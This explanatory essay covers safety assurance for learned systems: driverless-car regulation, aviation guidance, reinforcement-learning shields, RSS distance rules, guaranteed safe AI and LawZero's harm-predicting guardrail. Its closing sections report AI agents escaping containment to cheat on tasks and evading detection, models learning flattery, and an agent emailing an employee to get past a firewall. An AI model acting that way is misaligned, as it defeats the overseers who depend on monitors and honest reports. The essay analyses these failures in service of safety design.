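Neither California nor Texas requires a self-driving car's behaviour to be produced by a particular method. California has one of the more demanding systems. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. Applicants must define the conditions in which their cars can operate, certify that the cars can obey traffic law there, maintain a communication link with each car, and carry at least $5 million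 in insurance or an equivalent. Texas's simpler law, passed in 2025, requires companies to certify, among other things, that a car can obey traffic law and can stop safely if its system fails.

The permits matter mainly because a state can withdraw them. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions. It was dangerous here because the software had misjudged the crash, an error that an optimised policy could also make.

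Waymo has the largest body of crash data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared its driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%), and injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent (87% to 99%). The interval for serious injuries is wide because there were few such crashes. Waymo researchers led the study, but much of the crash data is public because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes.

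Insurance claims support the same conclusion. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, examined 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars. The cars led to nine liability claims for property damage and two for injuries, compared with an expected 78 and 26 for human drivers over the same distance.

These results are much easier to interpret than Tesla's because no driver was there to correct the car. They apply only to the places and conditions in which Waymo operates, and they provide little evidence about deaths. American roads have about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the expected number for average driving is less than one in 56.7 million miles and only two or three in 200 million.

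A system with a low average crash rate, such as Waymo's, can still have a specific weakness that rare situations expose. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus that was letting children off. Waymo updated its software and issued a recall that December, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after an update.

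NHTSA also has two open investigations into Tesla's system. One concerns traffic violations such as driving through red lights, and the other whether the system detects when glare or something else has degraded its cameras and warns the driver. ETSC raised both with European officials. RDW responds to comparisons with the United States by saying that the European software is different. That is a fair reason not to assume that the European cars have the same faults, but it also weakens any argument for European approval based on American collision rates.

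### What aviation authorities would admit

Under aircraft software rules, developers must trace code to requirements. This doesn't suit neural networks, because no requirement determines whether a single weight is 0.31 or 0.29. Aviation authorities have therefore been looking for other evidence.

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning describes a process called *learning assurance*. Developers define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training and test data cover them, record how they trained the network, and check that it still works properly after they install it on the aircraft's computer. The guidance covers *supervised learning*, in which every training example comes with a correct answer, and *unsupervised learning*, in which a network finds patterns in examples without answers. It leaves reinforcement learning for later and excludes systems that continue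 to learn in service.

This boundary separates two of the networks for unmanned aircraft described earlier. Julian and colleagues used supervised learning to train theirs to reproduce scores from the ACAS Xu table. Cone and colleagues used reinforcement learning, so the guidance would not cover their network even if it performed better.

In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this approach into formal specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal covers systems that assist a person or work with one as a team, but not systems that act without human oversight. A learned collision avoidance system could fit this framework if it advised a pilot, but not if it flew the aircraft unsupervised.

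The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes between "learned" AI, whose behaviour is fixed before use, and "learning" AI, which changes during operation. The FAA intends to move gradually, starting with uses where failure would do little harm, and expects each new version of a learned system to need checking again.

SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing aeronautical products that contain machine learning. Its first version concentrates on supervised learning that finishes before the product enters service. Researchers have tried the draft on the ACAS Xu networks, an unusually favourable case because the original table contains the correct answers.

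Neither EASA nor the FAA is known to have certified a learned function for a safety-critical task on an airliner. Companies have sought approval for camera systems that detect other aircraft or help a pilot line up with a runway. The pilot can check the results of these perception systems, which do not control the aircraft.

### The conditions compared

| | Who acts | Changes after approval | Limits on use | Monitoring |
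|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | A pilot follows its advice | Revised logic needs new validation | No advisories close to the ground | EUROCONTROL asked for monitoring in service |
| Tesla's system in Europe | The car, with a driver watching | Updates that affect approved functions need approval | At most 10% over the speed limit, hands on the wheel above 130 km/h | Monthly reports to RDW |
| Driverless taxis in California | The car alone | The company can update its software, but needs approval to operate in new conditions | Approved areas and conditions | Crash reports to state and federal agencies |
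| EASA's proposal for learned functions | A person, or a person and the system together | No learning in service | Defined operating conditions | Checks for inputs outside those conditions |

Both systems have a human in the loop, but the human's job is much harder with Tesla's network than with ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa only advises a pilot. If it wrongly gives no instruction, the pilot and controllers are still trying to keep the aircraft apart. Its rare instructions tell a trained professional exactly when to act and what to do. Tesla's network acts first, and the driver has to notice when it is wrong, often without any alarm and after perhaps hours in which it made no mistake.

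Regulators also differ on how often a system may change. Every ACAS Xa unit runs a prescribed logic that takes years to revise. Companies can retrain driving networks far more often, and a new version may improve in most situations but get worse in a few. A year of crash records may therefore combine results from several versions, each used for only part of the total distance.

Freezing a network would solve that problem but would also block improvements. In Tesla's North American data, the rate of minor collisions while the system was on fell by about 40% from 2024 to 2025 on every type of road except motorways, where it hardly changed. Changes in where and when people used the system may explain some of that fall, but a regulator that had insisted on the 2024 version might have kept a less safe system in use.

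## Can an explicit model keep a learned system safe?

The cap on how far Tesla's network may exceed the speed limit is a written rule that constrains a learned policy. The network still chooses the path, but anyone can read the number that limits its speed. Engineers can go further by adding a *runtime monitor*, a separate component that checks each action the network proposes and overrides the unsafe ones. If the monitor works from an explicit model, an auditor can examine that model instead of the network's millions of weights.

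### Computing a shield

Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a monitor a *shield*. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a safety property, such as "never hit a wall", and a simplified version of the MDP that lists the possible results of each action without their probabilities. Their algorithm treats the problem as a game against an environment that always makes the worst possible move, and finds every state from which the system can stay safe indefinitely. The shield permits an action only if every possible result is one of these states.

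In an invented example, a robot is moving along a row of squares towards a wall. At each step it can speed up by one, hold its speed or slow down by one, and it then moves as many squares as its new speed, up to three. Its distance is 1 in the last square before the wall, and it crashes at 0. The computer works backwards from the crashes:

1. It rules out states in which even braking leads straight to a crash. At speed 3 the robot still moves two squares after braking, so distances 1 and 2 are out. At speed 2 it still moves one square, so distance 1 is out.
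2. It rules out speed 3 at distance 3, because braking there leads to speed 2 at distance 1, which is already out.
3. It finds nothing more to rule out. At speed 3 and distance 4, the robot can still brake to a stop in the last square.

The robot therefore needs to be at least 2 squares from the wall at speed 2 and at least 4 at speed 3. Suppose it is 6 squares away at speed 2, and the network selects the action to speed up. That would leave it 3 squares away at speed 3, which is too close, so the shield blocks the action. The shield would let the robot hold its speed.

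This calculation can produce limits that nobody wrote down. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The inflow is at most 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the next three seconds could add six litres.

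A shield can either give the network a list of safe actions to choose from or correct the network's choice afterwards. Correction also works on a network that has finished training. A network trained with a correcting shield may never have learned to avoid the unsafe actions itself, so the shield has to stay on in service.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on small problems. On a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to avoid walls and could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Computing the shield took two seconds. Only robots without a shield had negative total rewards during training, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In a simple driving simulation, an unshielded network was still crashing when training ended, while the shielded one never crashed.

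The researchers also added a shield to a network that played the Atari game Seaquest using screen images. The shield enforced two rules about when the player's submarine may surface, and the network scored as well as before. But the shield got the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator rather than from the images, and a car on a real road has no such source of exact information.

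Leaving out probabilities also makes a shield very cautious, because it treats a one-in-a-billion event like a likely one. Any oncoming car could swerve across the line, so a shield that allowed for this would never let a car use a two-way road. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) belongs to a line of work that limits the probability of harm instead. For each action, a computer can calculate the lowest probability of harm that the system could still achieve afterwards:

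$$P(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} P(s',a')$$

Here $P$ is 1 in any state where the harm has happened. This is the Bellman equation with harm as the only penalty. But a shield that allows every action with $P$ below 1% can still let the total risk exceed 1%. If each of 100 successive actions adds a 1% risk, the chance of harm is 63%, so a probabilistic shield must also account for the risks of later actions.

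A shield also needs transition probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the shield's MDP, which helps where no model exists. But the shield may then be least accurate about rare dangers, because it has the fewest examples of them.

### A safe distance between cars

Mobileye, the driver-assistance supplier, proposed a set of explicit rules for cars called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from five common-sense rules:

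1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the car in front.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when changing lanes.
3. Do not insist on having priority if another driver fails to yield.
4. Allow for road users who may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

They turn each rule into mathematics. For the first, suppose a car at speed $v_r$ is following another at speed $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate $b_{\max}$ and stops after travelling $v_f^2/2b_{\max}$. The rear car needs a response time $\rho$, during which it may even be accelerating at up to $a$. It covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2$ in that time and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. It then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$. The minimum safe distance is the rear car's total stopping distance minus the front car's:

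$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. After the two cars reach the same speed, the front one is slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

In an illustrative case, one car follows another, both at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of half a second, then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 40 metres.

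When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must respond within $\rho$ and then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. The car starts with a safe gap, and each dangerous period ends with another safe gap or a stop, without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal verification of RSS that depends on showing that the cars always keep enough distance to stop before they collide.

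The rules do not depend on how the car chooses its path, so they can limit a learned network. To handle many vehicles at once, the monitor calculates the highest acceleration that each nearby vehicle allows and applies the lowest limit. ACAS X combines intruders in a similar way, and its worst-cost rule can steer an aircraft into the gap between two of them. RSS avoids contradictory demands by never requiring a car to speed up for someone behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that even a slight change to this definition could break the proof.

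RSS guarantees that the car will not cause an accident, provided that other drivers stay within the assumed limits. It cannot guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car with others on all sides cannot stop them from hitting it. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops five metres sooner, and a car following at exactly the safe distance could hit it. Assuming unlimited braking would remove that risk, but would raise the safe distance to 65 metres, because the following car would have to allow for the car ahead stopping instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these parameters, since they determine how much road space a given level of safety requires.

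*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) objects that road conditions vary too much for a single set of numbers. A rule for all conditions would have to assume that the rear car is on ice and the front car on dry road. If the rear car can brake at only 2 m/s², the safe distance in the example rises to 95.5 metres, and few people would want a car that kept such a gap on a dry day. Adjusting the numbers to the conditions instead would require the car to estimate its grip on the road. Two cars that have both followed the rules may also become dangerously close if conditions change suddenly, for example when the rear car reaches an icy patch.

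### Two driving systems in one car

Other designs run a complete conventional driving system alongside the learned one. Nikkei Business reports that NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end network with a safety-certified perception and planning system, and that a component selects one of their paths in real time. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the company's driving software.

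The car always has a complete alternative path, which is an advantage over a simple shield that might only be able to brake. The difficulty is choosing between the paths. Suppose the end-to-end network swerves around a fallen mattress that the conventional system has not detected. If the selector relies on the conventional system's list of objects, it rates the swerve as unnecessary and slightly risky, and chooses to drive straight on. If it follows the network whenever the two disagree, the conventional system provides no protection. A good selector therefore needs independent evidence about which system is right.

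Monitors also reject safe paths. Suppose a network proposes a dangerous path once in 100,000 decisions, and a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous paths but also rejects one safe path in 1,000. The monitor then intervenes needlessly about 100 times for each dangerous path it catches. If a needless intervention, such as sudden braking, causes a crash one time in 100, the monitor causes about as many crashes as it prevents, even if every dangerous path would have ended in a crash. The designers of ACAS X set a penalty for each alert because of this problem. An ordinary shield has no such penalty and intervenes as little as its model allows, which can still be very often if the model is cautious.

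### Where the guarantee stops

Shields, RSS and paired driving systems share a weakness, because any guarantee depends on correct information about the state and on a model that includes the danger. The probability of harm is at most

$$\Pr(\text{wrong state}) + \Pr(\text{danger outside the model}) + \Pr(\text{harm when both are right})$$

A proof can reduce the last term to zero but leaves the first two unchanged. If the sensors miss one pedestrian in a million, no proof about braking can support a claim of one failure in a billion. Engineers still have to test perception, though this is easier than testing a whole driving system because they can check detections against labelled recordings.

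In the game Alshiekh and colleagues use, any event outside the model counts as a win for the system, so the shield is not designed to handle it. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco pulled over because it had misclassified the crash as a side impact. A monitor using the same classification would have approved that decision.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose the same kind of check for AI systems powerful enough to threaten many people. Their design has three parts:

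- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, which others can check.

The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier checks its outputs and their consequences. For instance, an AI might design molecules for medical research, and the specification could limit how harmful they may be. The world model would predict each molecule's effects, and a laboratory would make only those that passed verification.

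Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot replace such a guarantee. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. But bridge engineers had an advantage that AI developers lack, because steel follows known physics and cannot work around a safety rule.

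The proposal ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no world model, and assumptions are hidden in the training data, as in an end-to-end driving network. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Level 2 is a learned system that generates causal models, and people can test the system against models they already trust. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models. The ACAS X transition model is roughly at this level. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics, and level 5 requires a specification that holds in every possible world. One system can mix levels, for example with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a much weaker model of the people around it.

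### Can anyone write the model?

Critics doubt that anyone can model people well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to a general AI. They suggest listing possible behaviours instead and requiring the system to be safe whichever one occurs. RSS already does this when it assumes the front car may brake in any way up to a limit.

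This works only if the set is small enough to leave the system some safe actions, which may not be the case for a chatbot. Some conceivable reader could respond to almost any advice by doing something harmful, so guaranteeing safety for every conceivable reader would mean forbidding almost all advice. Designers could allow more advice by limiting the guarantee to "reasonable" readers, but it would then depend on a claim about people that may be false.

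Biology raises a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Researchers have to infer those facts from experiments, so the guarantee can be no more reliable than the experiments.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a policy that is provably safe in the model stays safe for $n$ steps in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, by much the same reasoning as the simulation lemma. For an AI agent that takes a million steps, a 99% guarantee requires an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 100 million. Where people understand the world poorly, a realistic $\varepsilon$ may therefore make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

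They also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI would need to predict the world well to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably. This offers limited reassurance, because the accurate model might exist only in the AI's weights, where nobody can read it. Their better argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and writing them down in a model at least lets people criticise them.

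Harm is hard to specify too. To establish that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a verifier would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of each user's circumstances. A rule against advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful removes the need to model those circumstances, but somebody then has to extract the AI's beliefs from its network. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest measurable substitutes for limited tasks, such as a maximum toxicity for a molecule or a minimum distance from a pedestrian. A substitute can omit something important. The Tartu cars, for example, drove around the penalised stop line.

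Another objection is that a sufficiently detailed world model would have to be learned, and would then be as opaque as the AI it is supposed to check. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that language models write the world model as a program that experts can read. But a program that describes a hospital or an economy could be far too long for them to audit fully.

### Cheaper proofs

The verifier has improved fastest. Formal verification of software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Such proofs are useful even if nobody trusts the AI that wrote them, because a small, separate program can check every step.

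These results support the claim that AI can help with proofs, but they provide little evidence about world models. A program's behaviour follows from exact rules, unlike a patient's or a driver's. The property to be proved is also easier to state for software, since "this code never writes outside its assigned memory" has a precise meaning that "this plan harms nobody" lacks.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on guaranteed safe AI through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work behind a mathematical "gatekeeper", and to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind one. ARIA also planned a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI for the job. It cancelled the competition in November 2025 because general-purpose models were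 improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025).

Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The £18 million reserved for training AI goes instead to open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

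Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because it needs no model of human biology or behaviour. HACMS, an earlier American programme, used formally verified software on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and the verified parts withstood sustained attacks by testers. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control. For later work on physical systems, Ammann describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate that covers all three together. This design is similar to the paired driving systems but adds a proof.

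Ammann also points out that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so human reviewers will need to concentrate on these. An AI could write a valid proof of the wrong property, and the proof checker would accept it.

### A learned predictor as the guardrail

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of the researchers behind the 2024 proposal, is pursuing a different design. His non-profit, LawZero, is developing *Scientist AI*, a learned system that would estimate the probability of harm instead of relying on a human-written world model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument for the system's safety.

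Before the system learns from text, a separate process labels each statement by its source. "Smith wrote that the drug is safe" goes into the training data as a fact about Smith. Whether the drug is safe remains a hidden variable, and the predictor estimates its probability from all the evidence. The aim is to explain what people write without imitating it. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence invariance* and argue that it removes the main incentive to manipulate anyone.

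As a guardrail, the predictor estimates the probability of a harm $H$ if the system releases an answer or takes an action, and the probability if it does not. Ordinary code blocks the action when

$$\ln\frac{Q(H \mid \text{act})}{1-Q(H \mid \text{act})} - \ln\frac{Q(H \mid \text{abstain})}{1-Q(H \mid \text{abstain})} > \alpha$$

where $Q$ is the predictor's estimate. The threshold $\alpha$ is a written number that people can debate, like the alert cost in ACAS X. Its effect is not obvious, though. With $\alpha = 2$, the guardrail would block an action that raised the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000, but allow one that raised it from 10% to 40%, because log-odds measure relative changes more than absolute ones. Designers would probably need different thresholds for different harms.

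The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into groups with similar training error. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training could multiply this share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a trillion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a thousand, the risk is at most one in a billion.

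Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because a serious plot would require the predictor to make many coordinated underestimates of harm. If a plan needs 20 underestimates and each has an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 20 is $10^{-40}$. But the answers all come from one network, so a single flaw, such as a blind spot for one type of weapon, could produce all 20 together, just as fog can make three detectors fail at once. The probability might then be closer to 1%. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small, but they have not measured either for a real system.

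The theorem covers only hidden goals within the predictor. It excludes ordinary mistakes, deliberate misuse, and larger agents that use the predictor as a component. The predictor may also miss a danger because the training data contain too little evidence of it. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling process must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm for it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, which will initially judge and block risky actions by other companies' AI systems.

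Scientist AI is thus only partly an explicit model. People can read the harm it is asked about, the threshold and the hypotheses it generates as explanations, but not how the network arrives at its probabilities. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could encode beliefs that never appear in words.

### How developers align general-purpose models now

Today's general-purpose models get most of their safety from training. They first learn to imitate human text. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that people prefer, much as engineers can fit a driving reward to people's choices between drives. Some developers also write down principles in ordinary language and train the model to follow them, often using another AI model to judge its answers.

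Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from 0 to 7. Level 1 relies on the intuitions of human judges, and level 2 on written principles that a black-box AI interprets. Level 3 uses hand-written formal rules for limited properties, such as the RSS distance. Level 7 would be a complete description of what people might want in every context.

Outsiders can read written principles and object to them, as they can with a cost function. But no separate component looks up the principles when the model acts. Training spreads their influence across the weights, as it does with the collision penalty in NVIDIA's driving network, so someone who reads a principle cannot be sure that the model will follow it. The great advantage of this approach is that a trained model can respond sensibly to requests nobody anticipated, including many for which nobody could write a formal definition of harm.

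LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that this kind of training can also create unwanted goals, because the model imitates human drives and learns to seek approval. Flattery is a mild example. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes more serious incidents in 2026, in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. These incidents show that current training does not reliably prevent such behaviour, but they do not show that Scientist AI would prevent it.

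An explicit model could help with part of this problem now. Engineers can define exactly which computers an agent may contact, and a verified firewall could enforce that limit however the agent was trained. The firewall would not need a model of people or a definition of harm. But if the agent is allowed to send emails, the firewall cannot check whether an email will persuade an employee to open a connection from the other side. Judging that requires some understanding of people, which for now only people and learned systems have.
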